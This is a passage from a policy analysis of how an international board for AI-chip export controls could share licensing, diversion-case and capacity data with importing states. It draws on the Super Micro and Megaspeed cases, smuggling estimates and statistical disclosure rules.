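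*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examined the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Commerce could choose signal timing or "periodic on-site audits", and Rehman objected that the text doesn't require inspections to be random or at short notice. The serial-number trick that Allen described makes this a serious objection.

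By December the Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law. Senators had considered adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three export-control bills, apparently including the Chip Security Act. As introduced, the Act would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Nvidia announced wider export-control programmes of its own on 30 November, in the week its chief executive was due to testify before Congress, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

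### Order books and factories

Allocation data record which buyers are to receive how many chips, and when. Sellers need these data to run their business, so they are usually accurate about who ordered and paid, but they are less reliable about where the chips went. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore by billing address, although shipments there accounted for less than 2%.

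Import records are much more useful when compared with a count of installed chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, because some of the chips could have been in storage or in transit. But only Nvidia had both numbers in full. According to C4ADS, Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

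Capacity data show how many chips, wafers or packages a firm or state can make. TSMC publishes its total wafer capacity, and ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines for printing the finest chip patterns, publishes how many it sells. Firms closely guard the figure most relevant to AI chips, which is how many processors a plant can package each month with the fast memory they need. Outside analysts estimate it from suppliers' orders. Equipment makers often know a lot about their customers' plants because they install and service the machines there.

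An inspectorate could use capacity data to check allocation data, much as the United States wanted the IAEA to do with centrifuge parts. If sellers reported far fewer chips than the factories could have made, the difference would need an explanation.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The three are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Prosecutors say at least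 $510 million worth went there in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

In this case, order records alerted Super Micro's compliance staff, who held shipments and began audits as the purchases grew. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. The buyer also had too little data-centre space for so many servers, so the conspirators allegedly produced false leases. The buyer's electricity supply might have been harder to fake than its paperwork.

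Inspections were less effective. Before a company audit in August 2025, the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers. They reused some of them when a Commerce Department official visited that December. Security cameras had filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between boxes. The footage and the group's encrypted messages are now much of the evidence. Prosecutors have not said publicly which record first made them suspicious.

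Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says the men deceived it.

A governor with only the inspection reports in this case could have concluded that the servers were still in Southeast Asia. The more reliable evidence was in private messages and camera footage, which criminal investigators can obtain but control bodies usually cannot.

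### How many chips have reached China?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It uses H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. Its central estimate is 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because many of the smuggled chips are faster than an H100, the central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips.

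Epoch AI's figure averages two estimates, with more weight on the first. For the first, its researchers added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it for undiscovered cases, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, they estimated how many dealers in China were selling restricted chips, assuming between 38 and 150 for 2024, and multiplied that by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gave 700,000.

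The Super Micro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total for the listed cases. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. Epoch AI's assumption about the share of smuggling that is discovered is even weaker. The median is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the range is 10% to 80% in the text but 10% to 60% in a footnote.

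Averaging also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Some of the same smugglers appear in both lists, so the errors in the two measurements are related. The true range is probably somewhat wider.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
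| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built on the figure from CNAS, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method to count dealers. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

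Customs statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but part of it could come from the two countries using different customs codes, as happens with trade declarations to the OPCW. A Malaysian customs officer with access to the individual export entries could explain more of the gap than an analyst in Washington who has only the totals.

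### What American law lets officials share

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects most of these records once BIS has them. Subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires Commerce to withhold from the public any information it obtains through licensing, reporting requirements or enforcement. The protection covers license applications and decisions, evidence from investigations, and anything Commerce obtains or supplies under an international agreement. The Commerce Secretary can release information only after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

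The department has long interpreted such protection broadly. In a case under the previous export law, recorded by Justia, it refused even to identify licence holders. It argued that it had promised confidentiality, and that competitors could combine the names with other available facts to learn significant information.

Other parts of the US government have much easier access. Agencies that enforce the controls must exchange relevant information, as long as doing so protects their sources. Other agencies can receive it case by case. A Justice Department opinion on the previous law concluded that officials needed a national-interest finding only to disclose information to the public, so one agency could share it with another without such a finding.

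The clause does not mention foreign governments. A confidential briefing to Malaysia's trade ministry is not clearly public disclosure, but the ministry is not a federal agency. Legally, the Secretary's safest course would be to make a national-interest determination, which can cover a single document or a whole programme. The law therefore probably permits sharing information with a broadened board, but gives the board no right to demand it.

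Congress does have such a right. The chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can request any of this information, and the committee may publish confidential material if its full membership decides that secrecy is against the national interest. In November 2026, House Democrats used their position to seek records on a Singapore diversion investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). If a foreign government gives information to BIS, American legislators can therefore see it and may publish it. This might trouble importing states as much as the prospect of their diplomats reading Washington's files troubles Washington.

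### Rules in Europe and East Asia

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods requires the 27 member governments to tell each other and the European Commission when they refuse an export licence. A government must consult the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale. Most EU countries make no advanced chips, so importing states already receive the names of suspect buyers under this arrangement. It works among governments that share a customs union, a court and EU secrecy rules. The public receives only an annual summary.

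Publishing only totals can fail to protect a dominant firm's information. In early 2025 the Dutch government left most of ASML's licensed sales to China out of its published dual-use export figures because a national total that included them would have disclosed the company's business.

Taiwan's strongest law protects manufacturing methods. Since 2022, its National Security Act has set a prison term of up to 12 years for stealing trade secrets in designated core technologies for a foreign power. Those technologies include advanced chip production. Ordinary trade-secret law and TSMC's contracts do more to protect customers' orders. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, the IAEA, the OPCW or the Wassenaar Arrangement, because China objects to its joining such bodies as a state. A chip board modeled on these bodies would leave out Taiwan's government, the one closest to the most important factories.

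South Korea requires companies to report or get approval for exports of "national core technologies", which include advanced memory chips, and generally forbids public bodies to disclose information about them. A Japanese law in force since May 2025 lets the government classify important economic-security information and share it with officials and company employees who pass a security check. Leaking it is punishable by up to five years in prison. The law makes it easier to share information with vetted people, but not with a government whose own checks Japan does not accept.

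### The questionnaire of 2021

A dispute in 2021 showed how firms react when a foreign government asks for their order books. That September, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department published a questionnaire for companies throughout the supply chain, with answers due by 8 November. It asked chipmakers about inventories, order backlogs, production times and how they allocated chips when demand exceeded supply. It also asked them to name the three largest customers for their best-selling products and give each customer's share of sales.

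Answers were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other tools to make companies provide data. This alarmed Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, had promised confidentiality to customers that competed with each other. A customer that learned of high inventories could bargain for lower prices. Companies also worried that the figures might help American chipmakers, and some in South Korea worried about how Chinese customers would respond. South Korea's trade minister raised the request with the US Trade Representative, and Taiwanese officials promised that companies would not have to give up customers' secrets.

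All three companies answered by the deadline without naming their customers. TSMC said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. According to press reports at the time, the South Korean firms described their customers by industry and their inventories by broad product type.

The aggregated answers were still useful for diagnosing a shortage. In January 2022 Commerce reported that it had received more than 150 responses. Chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days in 2021, and chip plants were running at over 90% of capacity. Nobody could trace a median to one firm, but these findings would also have been no use for finding a smuggler, which requires the buyer's name.

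The US government later required companies to provide some customer information. Under a January 2025 BIS rule, certain advanced chips from foundries, the plants that make chips for other companies, are presumed to need a licence unless the foundry can show otherwise. Foundries must vet some of the chip designers they supply and send BIS regular reports on them. Foreign foundries comply because their plants depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS has now narrowed the ways foundries and packaging firms can overcome the presumption.

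### What importing states see in late 2026

The rule of 19 November 2026, described by the law firm Morrison Foerster, will produce many more records on importing states. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. US-headquartered buyers are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them. The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says this requirement will stop Chinese customers from avoiding the controls by renting chips in other countries.

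The rule gives the five governments no role in the decisions. Exporters file the applications and reports with BIS, so Malaysia's government could know less about advanced chips on its territory than American officials do. Malaysia can learn more from its own companies or by making its own rules.

Malaysia and Singapore both collect information that the United States needs. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia now collects information through the permits it has required since July 2025 to export or tranship American AI chips. Singapore collects it through its customs and police, and in 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Officials can exchange evidence in such cases, but each government decides what to hand over.

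Agreements with the Gulf states also send most of the information to Washington. In November 2025 Commerce authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The companies had to meet security and reporting requirements that Commerce did not publish in detail. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can see their own companies' records but have no corresponding right to see each other's or Singapore's.

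The closest thing to an organisation of chip states is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. Supplier states such as Japan and South Korea were among its first members, and the UAE, Qatar and India joined in early 2026. Like a broadened control board, it includes both suppliers and importers, but it does not license exports or inspect anything. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reports that a draft American letter warned the 35 signatories of Pax Silica and a related statement on AI that they could not also join China's rival framework. If Washington enforces that condition, shared data will be less likely to reach Beijing through a member, but importers that want to deal with both countries will be excluded.

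In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco. The declaration creates five working groups to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). There is no public sign that signatories will exchange licence files or allocation data. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, where many container ships pass between the Pacific and the Atlantic, and questions how the United States will fund and monitor it. If the project goes ahead, Panama could help produce the kind of shipping records that reveal diversion, but it is unclear who would be allowed to read them.

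No importing state outside the EU appears to have a standing right to see another country's chip licences, refusals or allocation data. A supplier state may warn an importing government about a particular company when it wants that government's help, usually on the supplier's terms. The importing government cannot tell how many warnings the supplier has withheld.

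## Which chip information could importing states on a board safely see?

Suppose governments set up a control body for AI chips, with a Secretariat that keeps the records and a broadened board that votes on policy and on individual cases. Almost every record would help somebody outside, such as a smuggler, a rival chipmaker, a customer bargaining over price or an air force choosing targets. Four questions help to decide who should see a particular record:

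- What could a hostile recipient do with it?
- How soon does it go stale?
- Is it already public or for sale?
- Does the board need it to make a decision?

The staff should withhold any record the board does not need, even when sharing it poses little danger, because every extra copy can leak. The decision is harder when a dangerous record bears on a vote, but the staff can often answer the governors' question without handing over the record.

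In the table, "staff" means the Secretariat and "originator" means the government or firm that supplied the record. The times are rough judgements.

| Record | Use to a hostile recipient | Goes stale | Public or for sale? | Does the board need it? | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence statistics | Little, unless one firm dominates a total | In months | Some totals | Yes, to compare how suppliers treat different states | Public, a quarter late |
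| Named denials | Smugglers learn which front companies still look clean | In a year or two | A few names | Only numbers and general reasons | Staff, and officials licensing a sale to the same buyer |
| Plans for end-user checks | The buyer hides chips or borrows some | On the day of the check | No | No | Staff only |
| Results of end-user checks | Smugglers learn where inspections are weak | In about a year | Rarely | Yes | Board, grouped and without company names |
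| Closed diversion cases | Smugglers copy the method | Slowly | Mostly, in court papers | Yes, to improve the rules | Public |
| Open diversion cases | Suspects move chips and destroy evidence | When investigators act | Sometimes | Only their number and age | Staff only |
| Tips from secret sources | A government finds the informant | Perhaps never | No | Only what the staff concluded | Originator only, except for what it releases to staff |
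| Chip locations | Thieves, spies or bombers get a list of targets | In years | Large sites | Only how many chips are missing | Staff only |
| Allocation data | Rivals and sellers learn who is short of chips | In two or three quarters | Estimates | Only when chips are scarce | Staff only; board gets regional shares and waiting times |
| Capacity data | Rivals and customers gain in bargaining | In a year or more | Estimates | Rarely | Staff only; board gets a range or an index |

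### Denials, checks and cases

Licensing officials need the names of refused buyers, as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do, but governors have little use for them. A chip Secretariat could confirm that a buyer had been refused only when an official submits an application from that buyer. Each official would then learn about one company at a time, and the Secretariat would have a log of who had asked. A hostile official could still test names, but would have to invent an application each time.

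A refused buyer already knows about the refusal, since the chips never arrive. The complete list of refusals is more dangerous than any single entry, because a smuggler could use it to find companies that suppliers had not yet noticed.

Inspection plans should stay with the staff, because a buyer who is warned can prepare, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. The results matter to the board, but the staff would have to report them in groups, because a report of one failed check in a country with two large data centres would leave board members with only two companies to suspect.

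Whether suspects know they are under investigation is a better guide to whether a diversion case needs to stay secret than the case's legal status. The Super Micro prosecution is still open, but its main allegations are public, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company itself had disclosed two subpoenas from the American financial regulator. Researchers have also reconstructed smuggling routes without secret information, as C4ADS did from procurement and trade records. Once suspects know about an investigation, the remaining reasons for secrecy are to protect sources, witnesses and a fair trial.

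The board and its staff differ most in what they need to know about chip locations. Morrison Foerster explains that under the American rule of November 2026, the new licence requirement for data centres applies when they provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Data centres that share work count together, so whoever enforces the limit must know which sites are connected and who rents them. A governor needs to know only how many operators exceeded the limit without a licence, and what happened to them.

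The largest data centres are hard to hide. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services could probably find those with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A leaked register would therefore do most damage to the owners of smaller sites, including universities and defence ministries.

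### How a total can reveal one chipmaker

The staff could protect firms' capacity data by giving the board only the total, unless one firm dominates. In an invented example, four firms make the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Firm A makes 900 thousand a month, B 60 thousand, C 30 thousand and D 10 thousand. A's 90% share is close to the share of the most advanced logic chips that Scher and colleagues attribute to TSMC.

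Someone who sees only the total of 1,000 thousand knows that A makes no more than that, an estimate 11% above the truth. B can do better by subtracting its own output:

1,000 − 60 = 940

A therefore makes at most 940 thousand wafers, only 4.4% above its actual output of 900 thousand. If B and C shared their figures, they could lower the estimate to 910 thousand, about 1% too high. An equipment maker that serviced the factories of B, C and D could work out A's output exactly.

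Only firms that make these wafers can do the subtraction, and they are based in supplier states. An importing state with no chipmaker could not get closer than 11% without help. For this kind of data, the governors A should worry about most therefore come from supplier states, which already have a strong claim to a seat.

Statistical offices have dealt with the same problem for decades. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025), which European statisticians use, recommends the p-percent rule. Under this rule, a total is unsafe if

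total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

In the example, the left side is the combined output of C and D, 40 thousand wafers, which is B's only source of uncertainty about A. The rule requires this remainder to be at least p% of A's output, and each office chooses p. If p is 10, the minimum is 90 thousand, so the office withholds the total. If p is 5, the minimum is 45 thousand, and the office still withholds it. If p is 4, the minimum is 36 thousand, and the office can publish it.

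A simpler rule requiring at least three firms behind every total would have allowed the figure. Such a rule prevents B from learning A's output exactly, but not from estimating it closely.

Offices also keep p secret. If B knew that p was 4 and saw that the total was published, B could work out that C and D together made at least 4% as much as A, so A could have made no more than 940 ÷ 1.04, or about 904 thousand. Knowing p would cut B's error from 4.4% to 0.4%.

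This protection can hide most of a table. According to *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics blanks out over 60% of the more than 3.6 million cells in its tables of local jobs and wages. A chip board's tables would be far shorter but would cover an even more concentrated industry. Scher and colleagues note that ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. A strict rule would blank out many of the rows that governors most wanted to see.

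Some American agencies will publish a figure that one firm dominates if that firm agrees in writing. A chip Secretariat could ask for the same consent. TSMC already publishes its total wafer capacity, so it might agree to the release of some figures, though probably not its packaging capacity.

### What happens if the total includes older chips?

The staff could hide A's output by widening the category to include older kinds of chip. Suppose 20 other firms each make 450,000 wafers a month for those chips, raising the total to 10 million. Subtracting the output of A and one of these firms leaves 8.65 million, more than nine times A's output, so the new total passes the p-percent rule for any sensible p.

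The total also gives the board almost no information about AI chips. If A lost half its output, the total would fall by 450 thousand, or 4.5%. A governor could not tell this severe shortage of AI chips from the closure of a single older-chip firm, such as a maker of chips for washing machines, which would reduce the total by the same amount.

The wider total protects A only if nobody can subtract the older chips' capacity from it. If another report put that capacity at 9,000 thousand, any reader could calculate the 1,000 thousand that the staff had meant to hide. The *Handbook* gives an example in which the office withholds the output of one of an economic sector's three branches but publishes the other two and the total, so readers can calculate 56,600 − 47,600 − 8,002 = 998. The usual remedy is to withhold a second figure. A chip Secretariat would have to check each new table against its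 own earlier ones and against whatever companies and customs offices had published.

### Delay, ranges and indices

The staff could also disguise the original total in other ways. Each protects A differently, and each leaves the board unable to do something.

| What the board receives | What B can work out about A | What the board cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The exact total at once | At most 940 thousand now | Nothing extra |
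| The exact total a year late | At most 940 thousand a year ago | React to a shortage |
| A range, 750 to 1,250 thousand | At most 1,190 thousand | See changes inside the range |
| An index, with the first quarter set at 100 | Roughly how fast A is growing | Compare capacity with chips sold |
| A total that includes older chips | Almost nothing | See advanced chips separately |

Delaying disclosure does little to protect capacity figures, because a factory takes years to build and last year's figure is a good guide to this year's. Delay works much better for inspection dates and for allocation data, which lose most of their value once the chips have arrived.

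A range protects A well in this example, since B's best estimate of A's figure is 32% too high. But the total could grow by half, from 800 thousand to 1,200 thousand, without leaving the range. When the total crosses a boundary, every reader learns that it is close to 1,250 thousand, and B can again subtract its own figure to estimate A's. The staff should therefore set the boundaries in advance and report infrequently.

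An index shows whether supply is growing, which is often what an importing government wants to know. But because A makes 90% of the wafers, the index would mostly measure A's growth. Anyone who learned the true total for one quarter could convert the whole series back into wafer counts.

Statisticians can also alter the numbers slightly instead of removing them. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) describes methods such as controlled rounding, which leave no gaps in a table but make some values inaccurate. These methods would be a bad choice wherever a vote depends on a small difference, as it did with Iran's uranium limit.

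A range and an index would probably be enough for a chip board, provided that the staff kept the exact figures and did the detailed comparisons themselves. Capacity claims can already influence licensing decisions. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but the exporter had to certify, among other things, that making chips for China would not divert foundry capacity from American users. Importing states would want to know the same about their own users. The staff could tell them how many weeks their orders were likely to wait, which would be more useful to a trade minister than a count of wafers.

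### A tip about 2,000 chips

In a diversion case, the risk of sharing information depends on timing as well as content. Suppose an intelligence service tells the Secretariat that a shell company in an importing state has bought 2,000 AI chips and is re-exporting them. Before a search, almost any detail could help the company escape. Afterwards, the company knows it is under suspicion, and both it and its government have a fair claim to know why.

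Even the number of chips is sensitive. At eight chips per server, 2,000 chips fill 250 servers, and perhaps only one company in the country has bought that many this year, so the number could identify the company. If it bought 2,400 chips and only three employees know that 2,000 of them left, the number could also expose the informant. The staff should therefore replace the informant's figure as soon as they can with one from the seller's order files or their own inspection.

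Before a search, the records might be divided like this:

| Field | Staff on the case | Board | Importing state | Suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the tip, and how they got it | The supplier's name and its confidence in the tip, but not the method | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Company name and address | All | Nothing | A few officials who will carry out the search | Nothing |
| Number and model of chips | All | Counted among the open cases | What the searchers need to look for | Nothing |
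| Serial numbers | All, from the seller | Nothing | On the day of the search | Nothing |
| Route and final buyer | Whatever the originator allows | Nothing | Only the part inside its borders | Nothing |
| Date of the search | All | Nothing | As late as its law permits | Nothing until searchers arrive |

After the search, the division changes:

| Field | Staff on the case | Board | Importing state | Suspect |
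|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the tip, and how they got it | No change | Whether the finding depends on the tip | Same as the board | The gist, a summary of the secret evidence that does not reveal the source |
| Company name and address | All | Yes, if it must act against the company or the state | All | Already known |
| Number and model of chips | All | How many the searchers found and how many are missing | All | The number it must account for |
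| Serial numbers | All | How many matched | The missing ones, so that customs can look for them | The missing ones |
| Route and final buyer | All that the originator allows | The countries involved | Evidence its prosecutors can use | The allegation, in enough detail to answer it |
| Date and result of the search | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The American investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, followed a similar order, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June American agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments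 published this account only on 16 November 2026, about 17 months after the visit, to correct what they called inaccurate reports.

Singapore learned of the case long before the public did because its officers took part in the visit. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations. They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

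Nvidia could have alerted the suspect, Megaspeed, by putting the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month of the visit. The statement does not specify whether the listing or the visit came first. A buyer whose orders stop can guess that something is wrong. Investigators who want to surprise a suspect would have to ask the seller to delay the ban until the search, which risks letting more chips ship.

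The importing government, or one of its officials, may be involved in the smuggling. The staff could then approach a particular office, such as the customs investigators, instead of the foreign ministry. If they trusted nobody in the government, they might have to wait until the chips crossed a border and ask the next country to search the shipment. This would protect the tip but probably lose some chips, and the bypassed government would be angry when it found out.

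The tip may also be wrong. The chips could be in a warehouse waiting for a data centre to open, or a rival could have invented the story. Secrecy before a search protects an honest company as well as the source, since banks and suppliers might stop dealing with the company after one press report. But this secrecy must have a time limit. If the staff had neither searched nor closed the case after, say, six months, they should have to tell the board's chair that the case exists and why it has stalled. The chair would not need to know the company's name.

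### Excluding members who have an interest

A board could withhold papers from a member state, and ask its representative to leave the room, whenever the subject is one of that state's companies. In the case of the 2,000 chips, this rule would apply to the state where the shell company is registered. It should arguably also apply to the state where the chips are going and the state whose firm sold them, since that firm's conduct could be in question.

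Applied strictly, the rule would soon exclude most of the board. The five countries that the US rule of November 2026 singled out for diversion risk would all have an interest in any discussion of that policy, and they are among the importing states with the best reasons to want a seat.

Excluding a governor from a session can also warn his government. If Thailand's governor learns on Monday that he must miss Thursday's session, his government knows to look at Thai chip importers. The board could avoid this by sending every open case to a small panel with rotating members and an agenda that the other governors never see. Governors from the states concerned would then be routinely absent.

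Executives at chip sellers can also have conflicts of interest, for example through a personal relationship with someone at a customer. Board rules on exclusion would not apply to these executives, and a seller learns of a suspicion as soon as investigators ask for one customer's records. The staff could reduce this risk by requesting records on 50 customers at a time, only one of which they suspected.

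An excluded member must still be able to defend itself. It is easy to justify excluding a state from the early discussion of a tip, but excluding it when the board votes on cutting off its chips would be much harder to justify and would probably drive it out of the organisation. Members would have to accept that such a vote could rely only on evidence the accused state could answer.

### Tiers and marked copies

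Tiered access gives different people different amounts of information. The simplest arrangement for a chip board would put supplier states in the top tier, because they already hold most of the records. But importing members would then have fewer rights, and the governments of rival chipmakers would get the capacity data.

Access tiers based on tasks would be fairer. A licensing official in any member state could look up a buyer who had just applied. A panel of five governors, at least two of them from importing states, could read case files in a secure room but not take copies away. This would expose secrets to five more people, but the suppliers would know who they were. Each panel member's government would need to instruct them to report only their conclusion to their minister, not the evidence. Suppliers could not enforce this, and some governments could not credibly promise it.

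Marked copies help to identify a leaker. A reporter who retypes a report loses any hidden code on it, but varying the wording is harder to defeat. If a report has six places where the staff can choose between two equivalent phrases, they can produce

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64

different versions, enough for a 35-member board. A newspaper that quoted all six passages would identify the copy it had used. In practice a reporter usually quotes one or two, which would only narrow the search, and two delegations that compared their copies could find the differences. The staff must also never vary a number that governors rely on.

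Marked copies help trace a leak only when the leaked text is published. A government that secretly warned a shell company would leave no text to compare. Marked copies therefore suit board reports, which tend to leak to the press, but they don't make it safe to circulate a tip.

### What proposals for AI bodies say about secrecy

Several researchers have proposed international bodies for AI, mostly to limit the development of dangerous systems. These bodies would produce files similar to export records, though the proposals do not focus on sharing such records with importing states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists locating AI computers as one of three verification goals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) models its proposal on the IAEA's monitoring. A body that copied this monitoring would also have to prevent leaks better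 than the IAEA has.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, have drafted a treaty with detailed secrecy rules. The technical staff must protect commercial, industrial and state secrets, and may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the treaty has an unusually broad exception that lets the director-general give details to member states or the public if that might be needed to reduce the chance of human extinction.

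The draft makes an exception for the two strongest members, the United States and China. The technical staff must give both countries everything the staff receive or generate, without filtering it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on making their own assessments, which is realistic. They also cite originator control as common practice among intelligence services, but it is hard to see how that could work alongside unfiltered sharing. Read literally, the draft would require the staff to give China an American tip about a secret Chinese data centre, so the United States would keep such tips to itself. The clause would also endanger a Chinese whistleblower, because the staff would have to pass the whistleblower's report to China.

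The draft also lets members take part in decisions in which they have a stake, rather than excluding them. Inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. States outside the Council would accept inspections without a vote on them or a right to the full files. This is a weaker position for importing states than an elected seat on the IAEA's Board.

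Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus more on collecting less information. They warn that verification could compromise sensitive information and concentrate information and power. Their remedies include limiting checks to very large uses of AI chips, preferring methods that confirm a claim without exposing the data, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

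Their scope is thousands of chips used for months, while Scher and colleagues would prohibit any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The difference matters greatly for secrecy because a register of sites with thousands of chips would mostly list buildings already visible to satellites, whereas one that started at 17 would include hospitals, small companies and university departments. A broadened board should prefer the shorter register unless smuggling in small lots turns out to be a serious problem. Smugglers who knew the limit would try to stay below it.

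### A risk to suppliers, or a hollow seat for importers?

A supplier government can object that filtering reports does not make it safe to give importing states seats on the board. Governors talk to companies at home, compare notes with each other and read the newspapers. One who knows the waiting times in a region and the size of a local importer's orders could work out part of what the staff had withheld. If the number of open cases rises from three to four just after customs visits a particular company, a governor could guess that the new case concerns that company. Importing members might also vote for fuller reports every year until little remained of the original limits, and suppliers could not take back what governors had already read.

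This is a strong argument against circulating tips, open cases and exact order books, but a much weaker one against statistics, grouped inspection results and closed cases, which make up most of what the table would give governors. The staff could also publish case numbers only twice a year and only as worldwide totals, which would make them harder to connect to any one event.

Keeping importing states off the board would not keep all secrets from them. Singapore had to know about the Megaspeed visit because it took place on its territory. Iran collected confidential IAEA papers dating from after its last term on the Board. A supplier should therefore weigh only the additional danger from giving an importing state a seat with filtered access to information. That danger is fairly small, though it would be greater if the member had close ties to the country that the controls were meant to keep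 out.

Importing states can object that the filters make them board members in name only. The United States would know the names of refused buyers, its own companies' order books and the tips from its intelligence services, while Malaysia would get only totals and a vote. Malaysia could approve or reject staff recommendations, but it would rarely know enough to propose alternatives.

Letting each state see the complete record about itself would be a simple solution to much of this problem. Malaysia could receive every application to ship advanced chips to its territory, with the buyer, the quantity, the date of the decision and a general reason. The buyers and sellers already know most of this, so the additional risk is small, although the staff would have to hold back any application that was part of an open case. Malaysia could then compare its own record with group figures for other states.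 If its importers waited a median of 70 days and those in comparable countries waited 30, it could demand an explanation. The reason might be harmless, for instance that its companies had ordered much larger quantities.

Seeing its own record would give a state evidence for its arguments about licensing, which would make up most of a chip board's routine work. The record would help little if the staff asked governors to cut off another member's supply because of a tip that only the staff had read.

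## How could board members check claims whose evidence they may not see?

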